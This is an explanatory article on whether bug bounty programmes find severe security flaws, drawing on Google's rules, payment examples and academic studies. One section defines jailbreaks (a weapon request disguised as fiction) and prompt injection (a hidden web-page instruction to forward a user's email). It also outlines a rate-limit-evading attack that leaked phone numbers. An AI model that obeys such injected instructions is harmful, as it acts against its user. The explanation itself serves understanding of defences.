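# Which vulnerabilities bug bounty programmes find, and whether they miss severe flaws

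## How a bug bounty works, and what severity, depth and coverage mean

A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in its systems. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple among the firms that run such programmes. Google, which calls its bounties Vulnerability Reward Programs (VRPs), paid over $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. A hunter is an outsider who looks for flaws and reports them to a programme. The internal team is the staff and tools of the organisation that owns the software.

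Security specialists disagree about what bug bounties achieve. Critics say that paying per flaw draws hunters to flaws that are quick to find, leaving severe ones in place. Defenders answer that outsiders find severe flaws that internal teams have missed. Both sides draw on the records of bounty programmes, which result from a long filtering process.

### The life of a report

Google's main programme, which opened in November 2010 and covers its web services, is a convenient example because the company publishes its rules and worked examples of payments. The rules set a scope, which is the list of systems and kinds of flaw a programme will pay for. Google includes almost all of its web services that handle reasonably sensitive user data. It excludes sites that vendors run under its brand and companies it bought less than six months ago. Hunters may not phish employees, enter offices or flood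 servers with traffic. Common low-risk findings, such as a trick that logs a user out, usually earn nothing.

Next to the scope stands a reward table with two axes. One is the tier, which depends on how important the target is. The other is the type of flaw, which depends on what an attacker could do with it. In February 2025 the standard amounts included these:

| What the flaw allows | Most sensitive domains (Tier 0) | Ordinary Google applications (Tier 2) | Low-priority acquisitions and sandboxed applications |
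|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on Google's servers | $101,010 | $75,000 | $1,337–$5,000 |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | $75,000 | $50,000 | $1,337–$5,000 |
| Bypassing controls on highly sensitive personal data | $50,000 | $31,337 | $500 |
| Running code in a victim's browser | $20,000 | $10,000 | $200 |

Google's reviewers also rate each flaw's severity, from low to critical. Wang and colleagues distinguish this rating, which describes the attack, from the tier, which describes the target. The size of a reward is a poor measure of severity, because full control of a server at a neglected acquisition earns less than a browser-level attack on a Tier 0 domain. Google also adjusts rewards for report quality, multiplying them by 1.5 for an exceptional report and halving them for a weak one.

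Programmes change their rewards over time. In July 2024 Google raised its top standard reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues used this change to estimate elasticity, which is the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in reward. An elasticity of 1 means that a 10 per cent rise in rewards goes with a 10 per cent rise in reported flaws. Google cut its payments for flaws in the Chrome browser in May 2026, then in October quadrupled the base reward for memory-corruption flaws to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact ones, as Gangwar reports in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (2026).

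One report from 2025 illustrates the later stages. A hunter in Singapore who goes by the name brutecat had turned off JavaScript in his browser to see which Google services still worked without it. The form for recovering a forgotten username did, as brutecat recounts in *Leaking the phone number of any Google user*. Through it he could check whether a given phone number belonged to an account with a given display name. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities Exposed Phone Number of Any Google User* sets out how he built an attack on this:

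- He created a document in Looker Studio, a Google reporting tool, and transferred it to the target's email address, which revealed the target's display name.
- Google's password-recovery page then gave him the last two digits of the phone number.
- A program tried the remaining combinations, sending each guess from a different internet address to get round Google's limit on repeated requests.

On a server that cost 30 cents an hour, a US number took about 20 minutes.

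He sent his report on 14 April 2025. Google requires a valid attack scenario, and hunters may test only against their own accounts. The report then went to triage, which checks reports for validity, novelty and severity before payment. Google receives around 200 reports a week, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. A security engineer decides whether the report describes a real flaw, reproduces it, and files a bug with the product team if the flaw is confirmed. Most reports never get that far, according to Wang and colleagues. Too many reports can force a programme to stop. In October 2026 Google suspended its separate bounty for open-source software until 2027 after a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

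The check for novelty also removes duplicates, which are reports of flaws that someone has already reported. Google pays only the first person to alert it to a previously unknown flaw, and it closes a report if its internal team had already found the flaw. It also typically pays once per root cause, so a single missing protection that exposes fifty pages earns one reward. Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy* allows exceptions, for instance when a duplicate helps engineers fix the flaw faster.

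Duplicates are a nuisance to hunters, but researchers can use them to study rediscovery, which is when a second person independently finds a known flaw. Frequent rediscovery suggests that a flaw is easy to find. In *StubZero*, brutecat describes reporting a leak of internal data definitions at Google Cloud and joking about it in a group chat more than a month later. Another hunter replied that he had the same bug.

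A panel of senior Google staff sets the payment. It starts from the most dangerous attack it can think of, including attacks the hunter overlooked, and marks the flaw down if the attack depends on unlikely conditions. According to Security Affairs' *A flaw could allow recovery of the phone number associated with any Google account*, the panel awarded $1,337 for the phone-number flaw on 15 May because it thought exploitation unlikely, then raised the likelihood to medium and the total to $5,000 after brutecat appealed. The flaw itself had not changed. Severity ratings are judgements, so statistics based on them are also imprecise.

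Google repaired the flaw last, putting temporary protections in place by 22 May and withdrawing the old form by 6 June. Brutecat published his account three days later. Repairs are not always complete. After Google began to fix the Cloud leak, brutecat and the other hunter reached many of the same functions through parallel addresses that the engineers had not blocked, and showed that they could issue commands inside Google's production systems. The panel paid $60,000. A related chain of flaws three months later earned $75,000, and a further $13,337 when brutecat pointed out that one part still worked.

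### Severity, depth and coverage

Outside Google, severity is usually measured with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The assessor answers fixed questions about whether the attack works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, an account or some action by the victim, and how much it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control with no account and no help from the victim typically scores 9.8. If the victim must first click a link, the score drops to 8.8. Scores from 9.0 count as critical, from 7.0 as high and from 4.0 as medium. HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other organisations, derives its severity ratings from CVSS scores, using a conversion that Walshe tabulates in *Supporting Data-driven Software Development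 Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*.

Severity is how much harm a flaw would allow if someone exploited it. Depth is how much skill and time it takes to find the flaw. The CVSS base score does not measure depth. It includes "attack complexity", but that is how difficult a flaw is to exploit once it is known.

A severe flaw can be shallow. In 2017 Ezequiel Pereira, a high-school student in Uruguay, was testing Google's services with no particular plan. He used a common testing tool to change the host header, the line in a web request that names the site being requested, and gained access to internal Google applications. Google paid him $10,000, according to The Next Web's *Highschooler wins $10K for easily spoofing Google server to leak private data* (2017).

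One of Google's worked examples shows the opposite, a scripting flaw on an acquired company's website that an attacker can exploit only after a million requests. It earns $300, even with an exceptional report. The example is hypothetical, and exploiting a flaw is not quite the same work as finding it. Still, few hunters would find by chance a flaw that appears only after a million requests, and anyone who did the work would have found something minor.

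Much of the dispute about bounties is over how often severe flaws are also deep. If most are deep, hunters who look for quick finds will miss them, as critics fear, but if many are shallow, the same hunters will find them. Programmes routinely rate severity, but depth has to be inferred from signs such as rediscovery because reports seldom include how long a flaw took to find.

Coverage is the share of a system's flaws that a programme finds, broken down by kind of flaw and part of the system. It describes the whole programme and can be uneven. For example, hunters might find nearly every scripting flaw on a company's public pages but almost none of the flaws in its billing system. A programme can find many severe flaws and still have poor coverage.

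### Penetration tests, disclosure policies and the origins of bounties

A bounty differs most from a penetration test in its coverage. For a penetration test, the organisation hires particular testers for a fixed period, usually for a fixed fee, and agrees with them which systems they will examine. A good test report describes what the testers tried, including where they found nothing. A bounty pays only for results. Far more people can look for flaws, but the organisation learns little about where they looked and found nothing.

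A vulnerability disclosure policy gives outsiders an address for reporting flaws and rules for testing, and often includes a promise not to sue people who follow those rules. It helps people report flaws they find by accident, but because it doesn't pay for reports, it offers no financial reason to look for them.

Paying for bug reports began with browsers. On 10 October 1995 Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test versions of its Navigator 2.0, in a press release reproduced in the mailing-list post *Bugs Bounty??* (1995). The first user to report a particular bug would win a prize that depended on the bug's importance, according to the news report *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995). This has been the basic design ever since. *The history of bug bounty programs and incentivised vulnerability disclosure*, by Intigriti, a company that sells bounty services, dates the next step to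 2002, when the security firm iDefense became a middleman between finders and software makers. Mozilla (2004) offered $500 for each critical security bug in its software.

Google extended the model to live web services in 2010. In little more than a year, it received over 780 qualifying reports and paid about $460,000 to roughly 200 people, then raised the top reward to $20,000 (Google, 2012). By November 2026, it was offering $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control of its cloud (Arghire, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, 2026). Most smaller organisations lack the staff to run their own programme. Many use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which lists many clients' programmes in one place and can do part of the triage.

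### Flaws in language models

Companies that build language models also use bug bounties to find failures that often don't involve faulty code. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give an answer its safeguards should block. For example, a user might disguise a request for weapon instructions as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a whole set of forbidden questions, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

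A prompt injection is text, placed in material a model reads, that makes the model act against its user's or operator's wishes. A web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's email, and an AI assistant asked only to summarise the page might follow it. The user is often the victim of a prompt injection but is usually the attacker in a jailbreak. Programmes differ on whether they pay for reports of either. The separate AI bounty that Google launched in 2025 excluded both, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

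### The missing list

For both ordinary software and language models, coverage is the share of existing flaws that a programme finds, but programmes record only the number found. Suppose hunters report 100 valid flaws in a year, ten of them severe. The programme found most of the severe flaws if the system held twelve, but missed 95 per cent of them if it held 200. Its records would be the same in either case, because nobody has a complete list of the system's flaws.

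Comparisons over time have the same problem. If hunters file more severe reports this year than last, they may have searched harder, or engineers may have shipped worse code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number and types of bugs in a system vary as developers add features. They also leave open whether the high-value bugs that hunters reported differ from those that Google's internal processes would have found anyway. Researchers can try to estimate the unknown total number of flaws from how often independent finders report the same one, but the estimate depends on assumptions about where hunters look. Hunters tend to choose their targets according to a programme's scope and rewards.

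## The case that rewards steer hunters towards easy flaws

Katie Moussouris helped build the bug bounty industry before she became one of its critics. She started Microsoft's first bounty, advised the US Department of Defense before it launched its Hack the Pentagon programme, and was chief policy officer at HackerOne. She complains that organisations now pay outsiders for flaws that their internal teams could have found for much less.

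One of Moussouris's examples is a leading hunter on HackerOne who earned $119,650 for 15 reports in a single day. The bounties ranged from $250 to $18,000, with a median of $10,000, according to Duo's *Taking Hype Out of Bug Bounty Programs*. The hunter estimated that the work took about four hours, which comes to nearly $30,000 an hour. Each report described one of two familiar kinds of flaw. SQL injection lets an attacker pass commands to a database through an ordinary input, such as a search box. Server-side request forgery makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, often to systems that outsiders can't reach directly. Moussouris didn't resent the hunter's earnings, but she thought the company had made a terrible bargain.

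At a Gartner conference in Sydney, Moussouris said that most flaws reported through bounties are cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in a victim's browser and are easy to detect and fix. She argued that criminals and foreign governments have no reason to pay for simple flaws they can find themselves, although companies often believe these buyers will take any flaw they don't buy first. She also described a hunter who made a million dollars over three years from more than 1,600 reports, of which only 128 were critical, according to *Relying on bug bounties 'not appropriate risk management'*. In her view, a company that relies on a public bounty gets only the "appearance of diligence".

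She is just as sceptical of bounty platforms' advertised claim that someone is always testing a client's systems. She told Duo that this "is predicated on a bottomless skilled labor market". Of the 300,000 people then registered on HackerOne, about one in ten had found something to report, and only about a quarter of those had received a bounty.

Moussouris would keep bounties, but she wants internal teams to clear out the easy flaws first and programmes to make plain that they are paying for the hard ones. In *Statement of Katie Moussouris* (2018), she told US senators that rewards were producing more bug hunters but not necessarily more people to fix the bugs. In June 2026 she was still arguing that most organisations aren't ready for a bounty, according to Red Canary's *Mythos, AI paranoia and the bug bounty frontier* (2026). Her company, Luta Security, creates and manages bounty and disclosure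 programmes, according to the security conference LABScon (2026), so she gains if organisations decide that a bounty needs expert preparation, but not if they give up on bounties.

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy whose engineers examine clients' software, sells an alternative to bug bounties. Its post *On Bounties and Boffins* recommends hiring the best hunters as consultants. The post relies on *Fixing a Hole*, a study of 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and of Facebook's programme over 45 months. The 7 per cent of hunters who sold ten or more flaws collected 1,622 bounties, or 39 per cent of the total. Even the top 1 per cent on HackerOne averaged only $16,544 a year from 1.17 flaws a month, or about $1,200 per flaw, while the top 1 per cent at Facebook averaged $34,255, or about $3,300 per flaw. Trail of Bits suspects that many of these top hunters are professionals who hunt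 bugs as a side job, master a few classes of critical flaw and set alerts for new programmes where those flaws might appear.

This evidence is less independent of Moussouris than it looks, because she co-wrote *Fixing a Hole*. Trail of Bits also acknowledges that the most prolific hunters report the most critical flaws, so the few people who earn most of the money may also be finding severe flaws.

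Doyensec, another firm that sells audits, says in *Product Security Audits vs. Bug Bounty* (2024) that bug reports cluster at two extremes: flaws that hunters have talked up as critical, and trivial ones from automated scanners. Some critics have nothing to sell. In *Bounty Everything*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Ellis and Stevens argue that badly designed programmes can "perpetuate a world full of bugs" by supporting companies that release unfinished software and fix it later.

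Dan Guido, the chief executive of Trail of Bits, has questioned whether easy flaws are worth buying even at a low price. In *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, Guido (2014) considers a program whose maker can buy flaws for $500 each and patches more than ten a month. He thinks such a program probably contains so many flaws that removing one more makes little difference, and that the maker would do better to redesign it. He thinks finding a flaw is more likely to take years in software that has few of them.

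### How the payment rules favour quick finds

A bounty pays only for results, so a hunter goes unpaid for a long search that finds nothing. A successful hunter who once aimed to find a bug a day describes, on Searchlight Cyber's research blog, many later months of finding nothing.

A hunter who does find a flaw may not be the first to report it. Duplicates make up 30 to 40 per cent of submissions to bounty programmes, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), and a hunter can spend weeks on a flaw and then see someone else collect the reward. Hack the Pentagon received 1,189 reports, of which 138 were valid, and Moussouris blamed duplicates for that ratio. More hunters can make the problem worse. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research on the Covid-19 pandemic, when an influx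 of hunters disproportionately increased valid duplicates and so lowered the expected reward for valid work.

Suppose a hunter wants to earn as much as possible per hour. The expected hourly pay from a search is the reward, multiplied by the chance of finding the flaw and by the chance that nobody has reported it already, divided by the hours spent. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Easy flaw | Deep flaw |
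|---|---|---|
| Reward | $500 | $10,000 |
| Hours of searching | 10 | 400 |
| Chance of finding it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it is not a duplicate | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected pay for the search | $150 | $1,800 |
| Expected pay per hour | $15 | $4.50 |

The deep flaw has twenty times the reward and is less likely to be a duplicate, but it pays less than a third as much per hour. Its reward would have to be about $33,300 to match the easy flaw's hourly pay.

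Looking for the deep flaw is also much riskier. A hunter who spends 400 hours on it has an 82 per cent chance of earning nothing. In the same time he could try for 40 easy flaws and expect to earn $6,000 from 12 of them. Someone who relies on bounties to pay rent might prefer the easy flaws even if the expected hourly earnings were equal.

AI tools don't necessarily change this incentive. Oyama and colleagues note that language models have reduced the effort needed to find flaws. If the tools halve the search time for both the easy flaw and the deep one, hourly pay doubles for both, and the easy flaw still pays more per hour. The deep flaw would pay as much per hour only if the tools cut its search time by a much larger proportion.

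The hourly calculation describes a real motive for hunters, but not their only one. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 56 hunters to find out what mattered to them, asked 159 to rate the resulting list, and interviewed 24. Money was the leading benefit. Hunters chose between programmes by looking for signs that they were likely to find something, and scope mattered most. Three interviewees paid attention to rewards for low and medium flaws because a critical find seemed unlikely, but another three specialised in high-severity flaws. Hunters also valued learning highly, and they can learn from a long search even if they find nothing.

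### Why hunters move on to new programmes

In the example, the odds of finding a flaw are fixed, but in practice they fall as a hunter works through a programme. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how fast they fall, using dated payments from 35 public programmes on HackerOne from the end of 2013 to February 2016.

In their model, each find reduces a hunter's chance of another by a constant fraction, while rewards may grow from one find to the next. The expected payoff at the hunter's kth flaw is:

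U(k) = P(k) × R(k)

Maillart and colleagues fitted curves to the payments within single programmes. They found that P(k), the chance of a hunter reaching a kth flaw, fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while R(k), the hunter's total reward by that point, rose in proportion to k^1.40. The expected payoff, P(k) × R(k), therefore falls in proportion to k^−0.45.

On these curves, a hunter is only about 1.4 per cent as likely to find a tenth flaw as a first. A hunter who finds ten earns about 25 times the first bounty in total, an average of 2.5 times as much per flaw. The higher rewards don't make up for the worsening odds, so the expected payoff falls to about 35 per cent of its starting level.

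A hunter does better by working across many programmes than by staying in one. Across many programmes, the odds fall only as k^−1.05 while the total reward rises as k^1.24, so the expected payoff grows slowly, as k^0.19. By the tenth flaw it is about 1.5 times its starting level.

The best time for a hunter to join a programme is at its launch. Across the 35 programmes, the rate of discoveries fell roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme in its tenth week received about 40 per cent as many valid reports as in its first. Some programmes departed from this pattern, and Twitter's rate hardly fell at all. New launches also drew hunters away from existing programmes. In the simplest version of the analysis, each additional launch in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Younger programmes were affected most, although Maillart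 and colleagues had expected older ones to be.

This is good evidence for the critics' claim that hunters chase fresh targets. It may also mean that hunters leave a programme just as its remaining flaws become more valuable, since later finds paid more on average. But that average comes from the few hunters who found a tenth flaw, and they may be better than the rest. The data also contain no search times, so nobody can calculate hourly pay from them.

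Maillart and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion. They think each hunter has particular skills and habits of mind, finds the flaws those can uncover, and then finds little more. If so, a programme needs a steady supply of new hunters and loses little when the old ones leave. The critics would say that the departing hunter could have searched deeper but had no financial reason to. The payment records fit both accounts, because they don't show what a hunter would have found by staying.

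### The flaws that attackers hold

Some flaws matter more than others because attackers already know about them. In 2015 a team from MIT, Harvard, Facebook and HackerOne studied how well bounties remove these flaws. They built a system dynamics model, which simulates how quantities rise and fall over time. In the model, attackers and defenders search the same pool of undiscovered flaws. Attackers stockpile the flaws they find, and defenders patch theirs. A patch shrinks the stockpile only if it fixes a flaw the attackers hold.

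The benefit of a bounty therefore depends heavily on how much the two sides' finds overlap. In young software, both sides tend to find the easy flaws. Siegel and Moussouris (2017), in *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, give an overlap of 9 per cent for young software and 0.8 per cent for hardened software. In hardened software, hunters could report flaws for years and find hardly any of those in the stockpile.

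Lemos (2015) reports in *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* that the team concluded bounties work mainly by removing easy flaws. Paying for tools that find whole classes of flaw did more to reduce the attackers' stockpile. Moussouris added that well-funded attackers, such as intelligence agencies, rely less on tools than on close knowledge of their targets, so bounties for flaws and tools would have little effect on their work.

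The team also did not think defenders could solve the problem by paying much more. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* argues that if companies openly offered six-figure sums for individual flaws, developers and testers would leave their jobs to hunt for them, and nobody would be left to fix them. Google now pays such sums, but only for a few of the most dangerous kinds of flaw.

Facebook funded the research, and HackerOne, where Moussouris then worked, made its money from bounties. The finding that bounties alone are inefficient is somewhat more believable because it went against HackerOne's main business. But HackerOne also used the finding, announcing alongside the results that the Internet Bug Bounty, which it helped to run, would start paying for tools. A bigger weakness is that the 9 and 0.8 per cent figures come from parameters the team chose, not from counts of real flaws. Only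 records of rediscovery can show whether they are close to the truth.

### When severe flaws pay enough

The simple hourly calculation leaves out how hunters respond to one another. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) model this in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, counting a flaw as severe if its CVSS rating is high or critical. In their model, expert hunters can look for severe or non-severe flaws, while non-experts look only for non-severe ones. Attackers look only for severe flaws because minor ones bring them little money. Whoever finds a flaw first takes the whole gain.

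The company moves first, choosing when to release its software and how much to pay for each kind of flaw. Hunters and attackers then decide how hard to search. Severe flaws cost an expert more effort, and effort spent on one kind makes it costlier to work on the other, since time and attention are limited. Experts ignore non-severe flaws completely when:

K_s × (p_s + r_s) ÷ [(n + m) × c] > K_ns × p_ns ÷ (n + l)

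On the left, K_s is the chance that the released software still contains a severe flaw, p_s is the bounty for it, and r_s is the value to the hunter of the reputation gained by finding it. There are n experts and m attackers, and c is the extra cost of searching for severe flaws. The right side has the chance that a non-severe flaw remains, the bounty for it, and the number of hunters competing for it, where l is the number of non-experts.

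In an invented example, there are 10 experts, 10 attackers and 10 non-experts. The chance that a severe flaw remains is 0.2, the chance for a non-severe flaw is 0.8, c is 4, and a non-severe flaw pays $500. Experts will then look only for severe flaws if these bring more than $8,000 in money and reputation combined. If the number of non-experts rises to 80, the threshold drops to about $1,800, because the larger crowd makes easy flaws less attractive to anyone who can do something else.

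This complicates the critics' argument, because having many people look for scripting flaws can push the best hunters towards severe ones, as long as the severe ones pay enough. Programmes can weaken this effect by mistake. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that if triage sometimes rates severe flaws too low, hunters will expect to earn less from finding them. Google raised its payment for brutecat's phone-number flaw only after he appealed, and a hunter deciding whether to start a long search has to allow for getting only the lower initial payment.

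The model also has weaknesses. Gal-Or and colleagues focus on the case in which experts pursue only severe flaws, partly because anecdotes suggest it is more common. They allow for a reputational reward that comes only with severe flaws, but the hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed rated reputation among their least important motives. The basic version also fixes the number of experts. Oyama and colleagues let experts stay away when the expected payoff doesn't justify the effort, and in their version, attackers find more of the severe flaws first when fewer experts take part.

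The model also assumes that non-experts can't find severe flaws, a more serious limitation for the dispute about bounties. That makes severity and depth almost the same thing. It also rules out cases like that of Ezequiel Pereira, the high-school student who got into Google's internal applications.

### Severe flaws that are easy to find

Moussouris's example of the four-hour hunter has the same difficulty. The flaws were shallow, but the company paid a median of $10,000 per flaw. Rewards are an imperfect guide to severity, yet companies rarely pay that much for something harmless. An SQL injection can expose an entire database, which puts it near the top of Google's reward table, so many of the 15 flaws were probably severe. The company may well have overpaid, since its internal team could have found them for less, but that team had not found them before the hunter did.

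*Top 100 paid reports from HackerOne* includes other cases like this. The games company Valve paid $25,000 for an SQL injection, and Snapchat paid $25,000 for an exposed interface that controls its servers. HackerOne itself paid $20,000 to a hunter who could potentially read its biggest clients' undisclosed reports because of a staff member's mistake, according to ITPro's *HackerOne bug bounty platform breached by its own user*. A list of the largest payments can't show how common such cases are. Some of these flaws may also have taken longer to find than it appears, because a familiar kind of flaw can be well hidden. Still, a hunter who looks only for simple mistakes will sometimes find a severe one.

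Minor flaws can also be worth paying for. According to TechFinitive's *Don't panic, says Katie Moussouris*, Moussouris herself warned in 2026 against filtering out low-severity reports, because attackers can combine several such flaws to do serious damage.

If the incentive argument is right, hunters will spend most of their hours where they can find flaws quickly. How many severe flaws they miss as a result depends on the software. In new software, many severe flaws may be easy to find. When Microsoft offered up to $11,000 for flaws in a test version of Internet Explorer 11, it received reports of 18 serious security holes, according to Siegel and Moussouris. The critics' argument is much stronger for software that a good internal team has already cleaned up, because the severe flaws that remain are more likely to be hard to find.

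A company in that position can raise its top rewards, and Wang and colleagues found that Google received more high-value flaws after it did so. Removing easy flaws may not be enough by itself, because hunters can leave for other programmes. In the first invented example, if the internal team removes so many easy flaws that a hunter's chance of finding one falls from 0.5 to 0.15, the easy search pays $4.50 an hour, the same as the deep one. But the next company to launch a programme may still offer $15 an hour. The reward for a deep flaw therefore has to compete with the easiest flaws on the whole platform, which the company can't control.

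This applies to hunters who can do either kind of work equally well. A specialist who already knows the system and needs 120 hours to find the deep flaw, rather than the 400 others need, earns $15 an hour and has no financial reason to switch to easier flaws.

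## The case that outside hunters find severe flaws that insiders miss

In 2010 Facebook decided to have a different firm run a penetration test on its systems every week of the year. Alex Rice, who worked on security there, recalls in Duo's *Uprising in the Valley* that the 52 tests found about 80 flaws and that the testers were finding fewer and fewer. Facebook then opened a bug bounty on a Friday in 2011 and had some 300 confirmed flaws by Monday morning.

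Rice later co-founded HackerOne, which sells bug bounty programmes, and he was recalling events from about ten years earlier. He doesn't say how severe the 300 flaws were, and hunters may have already known about some of them and held them back. Even so, a year of professional testing had missed them.

Defenders of bounties argue that someone in a large crowd may notice what the internal team has overlooked, because people with different tools, training and habits miss different things. They can make this argument while accepting that most hunters look for quick finds. Casey Ellis, who founded HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd, told Duo that companies face an "army of adversaries" and that an "army of allies" is the logical answer.

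Meta, Facebook's parent company, reports that a hunter called RyotaK showed it in 2025 how a malicious application on its Quest headsets could make other applications run an attacker's code (Meta, 2025). While assessing the report, Meta's staff traced the flaw to Unity, a widely used toolkit for building games. The flaw affected software built with any version of Unity from 2017.1 onwards, so the internal teams of both companies had apparently missed it for years.

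### Why a weak searcher can still help

Suppose a system contains 100 severe flaws. The internal team misses 30 of them. The crowd of hunters does much worse and misses 80. These figures are invented, but they show why defenders think even a poor crowd is useful. The number of flaws that both groups miss depends on how far their finds overlap:

| How the crowd's finds relate to the team's | New severe flaws from the crowd | Severe flaws that both miss |
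|---|---|---|
| The crowd finds only flaws that the team also finds | 0 | 30 |
| The two groups' misses are independent | 6 | 24 |
| The crowd finds only flaws that the team misses | 20 | 10 |

If the misses are independent, the crowd misses 80 per cent of the flaws the team missed, the same share as for the rest, so neither group finds 24 per cent of the total (0.3 × 0.8). The crowd finds 20 severe flaws in every row of the table, so a company can't tell from the number of severe reports which row it is in.

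A better searcher may add less than a worse one. Suppose the company instead hires a second internal team that is as good as the first and has the same training and tools. If the second team misses 90 per cent of the flaws the first team missed, the two together miss 27, compared with 24 for the first team and the much weaker crowd.

Variety among the hunters also matters. If 100 hunters each have an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds it. If the hunters fall into ten groups, and everyone in a group notices the same things, the chance drops to about 10 per cent, and adding another hundred people who all run the same scanner would hardly raise it.

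Assuming full independence overstates what the crowd adds, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of the 100 severe flaws are shallow and half are deep. The team misses 10 per cent of the shallow flaws and 50 per cent of the deep ones, while the crowd misses 65 and 95 per cent. Overall, the team still misses 30 per cent and the crowd 80 per cent. If their misses are independent within each type, 27 flaws escape both groups rather than 24, and about 24 of the 27 are deep. The crowd therefore finds three flaws that the team missed, half the six it would find under full independence.

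### Evidence that people miss different things

*The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, by Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, cites an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known flaws. The flaws were of three common kinds: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, which makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. No developer found all seven, but a random half of the group had a 95 per cent chance of finding them all between them. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better, so a company might struggle to pick the right people in advance.

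This is good evidence that a group finds more than its members do alone, but weaker evidence about deep flaws. If only three of the 30 developers had found the hardest flaw, a random 15 would have included at least one of them just 89 per cent of the time. At least four must have found it for the chance to reach 95 per cent, so none of the seven flaws was very deep. The experimenters also gave everyone the same small program to read, whereas hunters choose where to look and may all avoid the same part of a system. The developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which in a bounty would mean more triage work.

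Evidence from real systems comes from Wooyun, a Chinese website where hunters could report flaws in almost any organisation's site without asking permission. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) analysed 16,446 reports that 3,254 hunters made there over three and a half years. According to *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (Peters, 2015), the 191 most productive hunters made about half of these reports, averaging 43 each. The other half came from 3,063 occasional contributors, who averaged about three each.

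The top hunters mostly specialised in SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Occasional contributors found more of the rarer kinds of flaw. Some of these let an attacker bypass access controls or run commands on a server. Others were logic errors, in which the code works as written but the rule behind it is wrong, as when a shop accepts an order for a negative number of items.

A programme that relied only on its best hunters would therefore receive much less varied reports. It might still receive the most severe flaws, because the top hunters' finds were slightly more severe on average. But occasional contributors may have reported some very severe flaws despite their lower average, since being able to run commands on a server is among the most serious web flaws.

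Jens Grossklags, one of the researchers, later presented a larger study of Wooyun and HackerOne at a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) conference. According to the transcript (FTC, 2016), 44 per cent of the Wooyun reports were of high severity, which is evidence against the idea that crowds find only trivial flaws. But Wooyun's hunters worked mostly for prestige, so its record is a better guide to what a crowd can find than to what hunters do when they are paid per flaw. Many of the organisations were unprepared for the reports, and about a quarter of the reported flaws got no response.

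Paid hunters also vary, including in how long they are willing to search. Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, combined the public records of 82 programmes and identified 2,504 people. About 60 per cent had earned only one bounty, and the most active fifth had earned 64 per cent of all bounties. Most of the active hunters worked across many programmes, but a smaller group worked almost entirely on two browser projects, Mozilla and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

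In a survey by Hata and colleagues that only seven people answered, browser specialists typically said they took several days to a week to find and report a flaw, while generalists said at most half a day. The specialists tended to choose a programme because they used its products and liked the organisation, although they wanted the bounties too. They also explained that their computers were searching unattended for much of the time, so a long search took fewer hours of their own work. The critics' calculation of hourly pay therefore seems to describe the generalists better.

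The payment records that Maillart and colleagues studied also suggest that large crowds are useful. Across their 35 programmes, the number of flaws found rose roughly as h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters, so a programme with twice as many hunters would find about 2.1 times as many flaws. But large, flawed systems may attract more hunters and also contain more to find. The data consist of payments, so they probably leave out hunters who found nothing. Adding hunters to an existing programme might therefore help less than these figures suggest.

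Maillart and colleagues conclude that hunters complement one another and that one can't simply replace another, so they question Uber's plan to use its 2016 programme to find permanent employees. A new employee brings only one person's skills and habits, and hunters who don't expect a job offer may lose interest. The same argument counts against Trail of Bits's advice to hire the best hunters as consultants, at least if the consultants replace a bounty programme. However, a company can pay a consultant to examine the parts of a system that hunters ignore.

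### What hunters cost compared with staff

Defenders of bug bounties also argue that outside hunters are cheap. The best-known evidence is more than a decade old. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190. Bounty reports accounted for 28 per cent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's.

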